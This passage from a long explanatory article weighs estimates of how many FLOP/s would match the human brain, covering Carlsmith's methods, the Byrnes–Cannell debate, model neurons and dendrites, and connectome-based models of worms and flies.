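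Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain doesn't do the work of a FLOP for less than Landauer's minimum energy, though not all agreed. One pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information, as when the brain reduces the trillions of photons entering the eye to a decision to dodge a rock to the left or to the right. Carlsmith puts more weight on how much energy real hardware uses. A V100 GPU uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum for each FLOP, and a typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> times kT. Neurons would have to be extremely efficient in some other way to do the work of a FLOP for less than the minimum.

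The ceiling is too high to help choose between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but it casts doubt on the most extreme estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a model which tracks the chemicals inside neurons would need 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. If the ceiling holds, most of that computation would simulate chemistry that isn't needed to match the brain's abilities.

### Measuring communication

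Engineers measure how fast a large computer moves data by timing a search through a large random network and counting the links it follows per second, known as traversed edges per second, or TEPS. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this measure to the brain by treating every spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. Multiplying 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS for the brain. The supercomputer record in 2014 was 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> TEPS, at the bottom of this range.

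AI Impacts gives two reasons for measuring the brain's communication. A spike's message is easier to quantify than the computation inside a cell. Communication may also be what limits the brain's performance, since the brain seems to use at least 10% of its energy to send signals along axons.

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures in eight leading supercomputers, according to Carlsmith's (2020) *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report. The machines had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing power would be 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

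The communication estimate multiplies synapses by spikes, just as the mechanistic method does, although AI Impacts describes it as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The main difference is that it then multiplies by 500 to 600, while Carlsmith multiplies by 1 to 100. The larger number reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in their supercomputers. Arithmetic has since improved faster than communication, so the same calculation with today's machines would probably give a higher figure for the same brain.

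Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, made a rougher comparison with a single V100 and thought the brain's ability to move information was similar to the V100's or worse, which suggests 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. The estimates from the two versions of the method differ by a factor of at least 100. Carlsmith didn't check either version in detail and gives the method little weight.

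### Carlsmith's conclusions

| Method | FLOP/s or calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional, from neural networks that model the retina | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>20</sup> |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup>–3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Limit, for 8-bit operations | at most 10<sup>19</sup>–10<sup>21</sup> |
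| Communication, from AI Impacts | 10<sup>16</sup>–3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and the chance that 10<sup>15</sup> is too little could be almost even. More than 30 experts informed his views, but they weren't a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect lower figures.

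Both conclusions are about how much compute would be enough to match the brain, which could be more than the minimum needed. Christiano expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the minimum for matching the whole brain would be close to what the brain uses. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

He also avoids saying how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain. We can ask how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries the same traffic as a steel one, but no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge until someone says in what respect. For the brain, the phrase might mean the least computation that could do the same tasks, the least that could do them in a brain-like way, or the least needed by any system that engineers could realistically create. These figures could be far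 apart, because a very small program might exist that nobody will ever find. Someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive needs the last figure, which can't be worked out from the brain's parts alone.

### Byrnes's case for a lower figure

Steven Byrnes thinks 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s would be more than enough for an AGI that could do science as well as von Neumann, after a few years of work to make it efficient. He uses Carlsmith's formula but favours the low end for each input. He thinks 10<sup>14</sup> is a better synapse count than 10<sup>15</sup>, because the higher figure comes partly from treating all neurons like the pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. He prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, since the neurons that fire fastest are small, and he allows only one FLOP per spike. This gives about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, or 10<sup>14</sup> with some room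 for error.

Byrnes would then cut the figure by a large factor, perhaps 100, because engineers could write the brain's algorithm directly as code instead of simulating neurons. He gives the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in a few steps but needs vastly more to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In December 2025 he added a second example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. An almost perfect emulator of the console strained a 3-gigahertz computer, but less exact emulators ran its games well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

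He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. The console is also an easy case, because programmers knew what its games were supposed to do. But his estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> doesn't depend on this reduction, which is why he calls it very conservative. That figure is close to the 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for home gaming computers.

David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thinks Byrnes's figure is about 1,000 times too low. He expects learning to depend on complicated chemistry inside each compartment of a neuron, which he imagines as about ten interacting variables that change 100 times a second. Simulating this would take roughly 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second in total. Byrnes might reply that slow chemical processes can't affect a quick thought, but Dalrymple points out that this argument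 doesn't apply to learning. His estimate would be much lower for a brain that only had to use what it already knew. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether an AGI must keep learning while it works, and Byrnes thinks it must.

### Cannell's objection about sparse operations

Jacob Cannell accepts that about 10<sup>14</sup> spikes cross the brain's synapses every second, but he objects to comparing this number with a graphics card's advertised speed. The card reaches that speed only on dense operations, which multiply large, full grids of numbers. The brain's activity is sparse, because each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others and most are silent at any moment. To run such a network on dense hardware, a programmer has to fill the gaps in the grids with zeros, and multiplying by zero takes as much computation as multiplying by any other number. Cannell estimates that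 the grids for the cortex would need at least ten times as many entries as the cortex has synapses. Updating 10<sup>15</sup> entries 100 times a second takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which is 1,000 times Byrnes's figure.

Memory bandwidth is another limit. A graphics card works best when it uses each weight many times per fetch, as it does when running many copies of a model together. A single brain-sized model would use each weight about once per fetch. Cannell allows one byte of data per FLOP, so 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s would require reading 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read only 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second, so the model would need about 100 cards even if the arithmetic took no time.

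Byrnes replies that an AGI wouldn't have to store a number for every synapse. He estimates how much an adult knows by comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that about 10% of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge GPT-3 has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He also guesses that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and has about 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person. These guesses imply roughly one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten gigabytes for all of it, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. An RTX 4090 could read all ten gigabytes 100 times a second.

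Byrnes has since considered a figure of 100 gigabytes and says it makes little difference to his conclusion. But the gaming computer's graphics card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. He could still be right if, as he suspects, most of what a person knows is not in use at any moment and the program rarely has to read it.

Cannell answers that the amount of information in a brain doesn't determine the size of an efficient circuit. A compact model such as GPT-3 uses all its weights to produce each word. A larger, sparser model can store the same knowledge but use only a few of its connections at a time. He thinks the brain is like the larger model, because synapses take few resources and experience is scarce.

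If so, Byrnes argues, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but he calculates that it gets less. He compares one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which take about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, with 0.3 seconds of activity in a tenth of the cortex. At a total of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, that activity takes 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell puts the figure for GPT-3 nearer 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP and allows that the brain may run at only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which makes the two about equal. Neither calculation is conclusive, because both depend on the assumption that two passes through GPT-3 accomplish about as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

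Cannell's argument is stronger if an AGI has to run something like the brain's own circuit, since today's graphics cards are badly suited to it. But Byrnes's AGI would run a compact program that does the same job and could avoid most of the inefficiencies Cannell describes. Nobody has written that program yet, so the figure of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is as much a forecast about future software as an estimate of the brain's computing power.

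## Which biological details count

Until someone writes such a program, models made of neurons are the only brain-like systems whose computing power requirements anyone can calculate. Those requirements depend mostly on how much detail the models include about each neuron. Carlsmith's upper limit of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s assumes Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. If the brain's abilities required a full model of every neuron's dendrites, his rough figure would be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, ten million times as much.

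### Three model neurons and their costs

In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, and w is the weight of each synapse that has just received a spike. After each time step Δt, the new voltage is:

V(t + Δt) = V(t) × e<sup>−Δt/τ</sup> + Σw

The constant τ determines how quickly the effect of an input fades. If τ is 20 milliseconds and an input raises the voltage by 5 millivolts, 1.8 millivolts of that increase remain after 20 milliseconds. When the voltage V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

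The Hodgkin–Huxley model also treats the neuron as a single point, but it calculates the currents that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub>m<sup>3</sup>h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n<sup>4</sup>(V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest possible conductance of one kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on V, so the program has to solve four linked equations in very short time steps.

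A compartmental model has a voltage equation for each segment of dendrite. For segment j on an unbranched stretch, it is:

C dV<sub>j</sub>/dt = I<sub>j</sub> − (channel currents) + g(V<sub>j−1</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>) + g(V<sub>j+1</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>)

The last two terms are the currents from the neighbouring segments. They make the effect of a synapse depend on where it is and what is happening nearby. Carlsmith's figures for the three models are:

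| Model | FLOP per simulated second, one neuron | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5,000–13,000 | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Many compartments | 10<sup>13</sup>? | 10<sup>24</sup>? |

The question marks are Carlsmith's. The last row, which refers to a detailed model of a rat cortical cell by Hay and colleagues, is probably much too high. Carlsmith started from the computation needed to run a neural network that imitates this model, then multiplied by about 1,000 because the network reportedly ran about 2,000 times faster than the model. But speed also depends on how well a program suits its hardware, and neural networks suit modern chips very well.

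A direct count gives a lower figure. The model has about 640 dendritic segments. If each took as many operations to simulate as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the whole cell would take about 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s. Allowing ten times as much for extra channels and shorter time steps gives roughly 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per cell, or 10<sup>21</sup> for the whole brain. The 2008 emulation roadmap's figure for a compartmental model, 10<sup>22</sup>, is much closer to this estimate than to 10<sup>24</sup>.

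### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The network that Carlsmith used came from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is by looking for the simplest neural network that could imitate one. They used the Hay model instead of a living cell, and fed it random spikes equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second. They then trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would spike, using only the spikes that had already arrived.

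The team first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit could imitate almost perfectly. The detailed cell was much harder to imitate, and they got a good match only with a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned the higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in the journal Neuron, gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

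That 99.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because the cell spiked only about once a second. At the threshold the team used to turn probabilities into spikes, the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds when the cell was silent, or about two false spikes a second. Some of these may have been real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the cell's synapses. The remaining excitatory receptors, AMPA receptors, open for a few milliseconds whatever the local voltage. NMDA receptors pass more current when the surrounding dendrite is already excited, and they stay open for tens of milliseconds, so the effect of one synapse depends on which of its neighbours have recently been active. After the removal, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell just as well. A single hidden unit was still not enough, so other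 features of the dendrites also make the cell more complicated than a point neuron.

### The cost of imitating a neuron and the cost of doing its job

The seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. By the direct count above, the network does at least as much arithmetic as the model it imitates, which suggests that much of its size comes from the method of imitation. Beniaguev and colleagues call its size an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller network that does as well.

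Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a smaller model. It has several memory variables that fade at different rates, as the voltages and chemical concentrations in a real neuron do, and a small network that updates these variables from the incoming spikes. It needed 53,000 adjustable parameters to match the accuracy of the earlier network, which had about 10 million. Adding up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before passing the totals on cut the number to about 8,000, and their smallest successful model had 5,329.

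If each of 8,000 parameters takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the imitation needs about 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> for the whole brain. Three years of work on the same cell had reduced the computation needed about a thousandfold. The whole-brain figure is probably still too high, because it treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, which is unusually large and elaborate. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only a few short dendrites each.

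The smaller model also helps show which details matter for predicting this cell's spikes. It needed 10 to 20 memory variables and information about which synapses were neighbours, but not a separate equation for each kind of channel. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron trained on the same data was much less accurate, scoring 91.2% on the test where the seven-layer network scored 99.1%. So point neurons fail to capture some of the Hay model's behaviour. It is harder to say whether they miss as much of what living neurons do, because nobody can yet record the full pattern of input to a neuron's dendrites in a living animal.

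An AGI doesn't need to predict a neuron's spikes. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane might take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. Spieler and colleagues note that no neuron's task is to imitate another neuron. For example, in a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, the dendrites and cell body are thought to compute logarithms, sums and products through complicated electrical processes, but a programmer could write the same calculation in one line of code.

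Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test of what a neuron can do. If a pyramidal cell is equivalent to a deep network, researchers should be able to teach the cell to recognise handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence for higher estimates of the brain's computing power, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

Researchers can also test whether complicated neurons are useful by building networks from them. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) kept the number of parameters fixed and varied how they split it between adding neurons and making each neuron more complicated. The best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity, both for adding two spoken digits and for predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. When the team quadrupled the number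 of parameters for the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory variables each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

Because these networks performed a task rather than imitating a cell, they give better evidence that complexity inside a neuron can be worthwhile. The best designs also had about as many memory variables per neuron as were needed to imitate the cortical cell, though that may be a coincidence. The result applies to one family of artificial networks, and it suggests that a larger number of simple neurons can replace complicated ones with some loss of efficiency.

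### Dettmers's case for 10<sup>21</sup>

In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. He was responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the firing rate. Dettmers objected that this leaves out most of what neurons do. He emphasized dendritic spikes, electrical pulses that begin in a dendrite and may or may not set off a spike in the cell body. Experiments in 2013 had persuaded him that these pulses process information.

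Dettmers compared a neuron to a whole convolutional network. In his analogy, the synapses supply the input, and the dendrites combine nearby signals much as a convolutional layer does. A dendritic spike acts somewhat like max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. A neuron also doesn't always fire in response to the same input, which he compared to dropout. He left out the cell's proteins and genes, so he regarded his estimate of the brain's computing power as a lower bound.

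Later evidence supports his view that dendrites are active. Carlsmith cites recordings from rats in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic spikes probably benefit the brain. Beniaguev's results also suggest that dendrites do more than pass signals along.

His inputs are less convincing. He gives the adult brain 10 trillion synapses, but puts three-quarters of its 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, with an average of 25,000 synapses each. That would be 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in the cerebellum alone, 160 times his total for the whole brain. The average seems to be based largely on Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 synapses each but are vastly outnumbered by granule cells.

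Dendritic processing may also take little compute to reproduce. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested an argument based on the branching shape of dendrites. If a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, and the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so extra branches can add only a limited amount.

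The argument works less well for Carlsmith's own estimate, which counts operations only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second receives only about one spike per millisecond in total. If a program has to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, the branches will need far more computation than the synapses. Carlsmith says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire.

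Calling 10<sup>21</sup> a lower bound also requires two assumptions that Dettmers doesn't establish: that an intelligent system has to reproduce every process in the estimate, and that no calculation with fewer operations would have the same effect. The figure is also about the most that Carlsmith's limit, based on the brain's energy supply, allows. If that limit holds, little or nothing could be added for the proteins and genes that Dettmers left out.

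### Hanson's argument that brains ignore most of their own details

Robin Hanson's reason for expecting simple models to work applies to any device that processes signals. The writer Tim Lee had argued that nobody could emulate a brain because it has no designer. Engineers can emulate a computer because its specification lists which details matter, but a brain has no specification. Lee compared a brain model to a weather model, in which small errors grow until the forecast is useless.

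Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replied that brains do have a function, because evolution shaped them to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. Any physical signal processor has far more moving parts than signals. To work reliably, it has to keep the rest of its internal activity from disturbing its signals. Weather has no such function, so nothing protects its large patterns from its small ones. A modeller therefore needs to reproduce only the signals and how each type of cell transforms them.

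As evidence, Hanson cited the roughly 200,000 people who had artificial ears, which do the ear's work without simulating its tissue. He also noted that people keep most of their abilities after a blow to the head, and that many can do their jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He wanted machines that could replace workers, so a copy of a brain that performed like a mildly drugged person would be good enough.

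In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee (2011) answered that Hanson had changed his position. Hanson had earlier spoken of scanning neurons and copying them into software, but identifying the brain's important signals requires understanding a good deal about how it works. Hanson said that builders would need to understand only the types of cell. That is a much smaller task than understanding the whole brain, but they would still have to know which of a cell's properties carry signals.

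His argument is persuasive about the smallest details. If every bump and temperature change scrambles the exact positions of a cell's molecules, the brain can't be relying on those positions to store a thought. The same reasoning casts doubt on the importance of exact spike times. Carlsmith describes a simulation in which changing one spike out of millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Real brains cope with constant noise, so they presumably don't depend on such exact patterns. Exceptions include the barn owl, which locates sounds using spikes timed to within a millisecond or less.

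The argument is much weaker for receptors, channels and chemical signals, because a system can tolerate some disruption to a part it needs. Ketamine, for example, blocks NMDA receptors, the ones that made Beniaguev's cell so hard to imitate. People can talk after a small dose, but a large dose is a general anaesthetic. The brain can therefore manage with fewer working NMDA receptors, but leaving them out of a model would be risky.

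The brain may also tolerate a disturbance because other mechanisms correct for it, so a model without them could be more fragile than the brain. Eve Marder, who studies the neural circuit behind the crab's stomach rhythm, told Carlsmith that some of the circuit's biological machinery helps it switch smoothly between modes, which most computer models can't do. A modeller who tested only the steady rhythm might wrongly conclude that this machinery was unnecessary.

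Artificial ears are similarly limited as evidence. They show that a living brain can learn to interpret signals from a crude replacement for one part whose job is well understood. If engineers replaced every part this crudely, no living tissue would remain to adapt. A better test is to remove a detail from a working model and see whether the model gets worse at its task, including when conditions change.

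### Glia, neuromodulators and electrical synapses

Neuromodulators are the clearest case of a detail that can be essential to behaviour without adding much to the computation. They change how neurons respond to their inputs and can switch a circuit from one pattern of activity to another, so a model that leaves them out may behave quite wrongly. But many of them act slowly and on large groups of cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a nerve ending needs several hundred spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, which may then drift through the tissue for minutes. A program could represent such a signal as a few numbers for each region and update them several times a second, which would take almost no computation compared with simulating 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.

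A connectome doesn't show where neuromodulators go or how each cell responds to them, so it is difficult to know how to simulate their effects. This is a large problem for anyone building an emulation, but a small one for anyone estimating the FLOP/s it would need.

Glia are harder to judge. The best evidence that they compute something comes from a 2019 zebrafish experiment that Carlsmith describes. Mu and colleagues found that astrocytes, a type of glia, keep a running total of evidence that the fish's efforts are failing, and then change its behaviour. This is a computation, but a simple one, since a program could keep the same total in a single variable.

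Most astrocyte signals take seconds, although some begin about a tenth of a second after nearby neurons become active. Astrocytes can also respond to activity at individual synapses, which affects the computing estimate more than their speed does. If a model needed one extra glial variable for every synapse and updated it ten times a second at one FLOP each, it would need another 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Adding this to a low estimate of the brain's computing power would account for most of the total, but it would barely change a high estimate. No experiment has yet shown that a model needs a glial variable for every synapse.

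Electrical synapses matter in some circuits. The simulated fly's escape jump failed in 2026 until its builders added an electrical synapse by hand. The current through an electrical synapse is proportional to the difference in voltage between the two cells, so each update takes only about three FLOP. But the current flows all the time, and a program that updates it every millisecond uses 3,000 FLOP/s per synapse, far more than Carlsmith allows for a chemical synapse. If every neuron in the human brain had ten electrical synapses, they would add about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which is still within his range.

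### Details that may matter for learning

All the imitations of the cortical cell leave out lasting changes in the cell, such as the strengthening of its synapses. Imitating a neuron that learns may require details that can be left out when its synapses are fixed. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses when it learns. There are far more channels than synapses, so simulating these adjustments could take much more computing power.

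The most useful evidence would be a biological detail that solves a problem simpler models can't. Benna and Fusi proposed one in 2016. If a synapse changes easily, new memories overwrite old ones, but if it changes slowly, it learns too little. They gave each synapse several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that it could record new experiences quickly and keep older ones for longer. Kaplanis and colleagues later added 30 such variables per synapse to an artificial network, which took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. This example gives a practical reason to add biological detail, and the increase in running time is tiny compared with the gap between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup>.

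## How much of behaviour a wiring diagram fixes

A connectome doesn't record variables like these, so modellers have to get them elsewhere. A wiring diagram is therefore most useful if an animal's behaviour follows largely from its wiring, so that rough values for everything else are good enough. Researchers have tested this mainly in worms and flies.

### Signals in the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest case, because its 302 neurons are recognisable from one worm to the next and make much the same connections. But the 1986 map left a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, some early attempts to complete the map relied on the unjustified assumption that a few traced neurons were representative of the others.

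In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether signals travel through the worm as its wiring suggests. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to pulses of light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

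The team compared these responses with a simulation based on the connectome, which followed signals along every route between two neurons. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but the overall R² was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many neurons with a direct synaptic connection showed no response, while some with only weak, indirect connections responded strongly.

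The simulation might have failed because it used the wrong synapse strengths. To check, Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit their recordings, without adding connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor. This is stronger evidence against relying on the map than the first comparison, because the strength and sign of every connection had been adjusted to match the recordings.

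Neuropeptides and similar chemicals carry some of the missing signals outside the synapses. The team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that release these chemicals poorly, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has few and weak outgoing connections, yet in normal worms it activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay inactive. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, some in less than a second.

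The experiment has limits. The engineered worms crawl at a fifth of the normal speed or less, and repeating the same stimulation sometimes produced different responses, even of opposite sign. The simulation relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. Chemicals that drift between cells may matter more in a tiny worm than in a large brain, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. A model could also get many pairs of neurons wrong but still reproduce a behaviour that depends on only a few. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* focuses on a core set of neurons that control crawling. Without a stimulus, its simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forwards.

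### Different parameters, same behaviour

Even a perfect map of the brain's wiring would not specify its physiological parameters, and watching an animal behave may not reveal them. One neuron might spike when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, with each input adding 1 millivolt. Another might need a rise of only 5 millivolts, with each input adding half a millivolt. Both spike after ten simultaneous inputs, so an observer who sees only the inputs and spikes can't tell them apart. But if a chemical raises both voltages by 4 millivolts, six simultaneous inputs are enough to make the first neuron spike, and two are enough for the second.

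Biologists call it degeneracy when different combinations of parameters can produce the same behaviour. The classic demonstration uses the crab and lobster circuit that Byrnes cited as a mechanism nobody can fully explain. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million three-cell versions of one of its rhythm-making networks, varying the synapse strengths and neuron properties. Very different combinations produced almost identical rhythms, which suggested that the circuits of individual animals might also differ considerably.

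Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether real circuits vary so much and whether a database of simulations could answer that question. The simulations show that many combinations of parameters would work, but they don't prove that animals use them. Even if animals don't, a simulated circuit that produces the right rhythm may have the wrong parameters and fail when conditions change.

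Degeneracy is less of a problem for someone building AGI, who doesn't need to match a particular animal. If many combinations of parameters work, one should be easier to find. But the same wiring can behave differently when its parameters change, so the builder still has to find a combination that works.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the opposite approach and hardly adjusted their model. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's central brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire cells. The connectome supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, and software predicted from the images whether each neuron excited or inhibited its targets. Most of the other values came from earlier studies. The model has one free parameter, the voltage change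 that a single synapse causes, although it is often called untuned. Minnick and colleagues explain that Shiu's team set this parameter so that sugar would activate a motor neuron used in feeding, and that changing it by 30% made little difference.

The motor neuron MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the model, then used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but always answering "no" would have been 87% accurate, because so few types have this effect. The model was right on 91% of all 164 predictions the team could test, and on 84% of those outside the 106-type experiment.

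Some of the model's correct predictions were not obvious. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although neuroscientists had thought they attracted flies to food. Activating these neurons in flies did suppress feeding. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons in the antenna would not activate a grooming neuron despite making 78 synapses onto it, while another group with 103 synapses would. Recordings confirmed both predictions. Counting direct synapses would have missed this difference, which arises in the model because the first group also activates inhibitory neurons.

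Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. The model therefore failed to predict the role of Phantom, a cell type that seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitor. It was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that probably works through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect similar failures wherever background inhibition or chemical signalling outside synapses is important, and they don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be right.

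Other groups have had similar successes. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a model of the male fly's nerve cord that predicted rhythm-generating neurons downstream of DNb08, a cell type nobody had tested. When researchers activated DNb08 in living flies, the flies' legs moved rhythmically. Predictions like these are strong evidence that a connectome can reveal what a circuit does, at least when the question is which neurons drive a particular movement.

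### Letting the task fill in the gaps

If researchers know what a circuit is for, they can train the missing parameters. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Because neurons of the same type share their properties, only 734 parameters were unknown. The team used deep learning to adjust these until the network, with a small decoder, could estimate motion in video clips. They used no recordings of fly neurons in training.

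Researchers trained 50 versions of a model of the visual system from different starting points and compared the best ten with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The ten models' typical prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where it was known. The models also correctly identified the two main families of motion-detecting neurons.

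With the real wiring but random parameters instead of trained ones, the models still accurately predicted whether neurons prefer brighter or dimmer light, but they poorly predicted how neurons respond to the direction of motion. Models given only the connections between cell types, not between individual neurons, did poorly even after training. In this circuit, the wiring and the signs of its synapses largely determine how neurons respond to brightness, but explaining their responses to direction also requires realistic parameters.

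Training didn't always find the correct mechanism. The fifty models split into three groups in how they used T4c, a neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies:

| What T4c prefers in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ in performance by less than 0.4%, although one has the neuron's preference backwards. Between the two groups, two neurons that feed into T4c swap roles. Someone who judged the models only by how well they detected motion could easily choose the wrong one.

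A single measurement, showing that the real T4c prefers upward motion, lets researchers discard the other groups of models. The remaining models also have the correct responses in both input neurons. Theoretical work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) suggests that this approach could work more widely. They found that a connectome often does not determine a network's activity when the properties of its neurons are unknown. But recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine it, as *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* explains.

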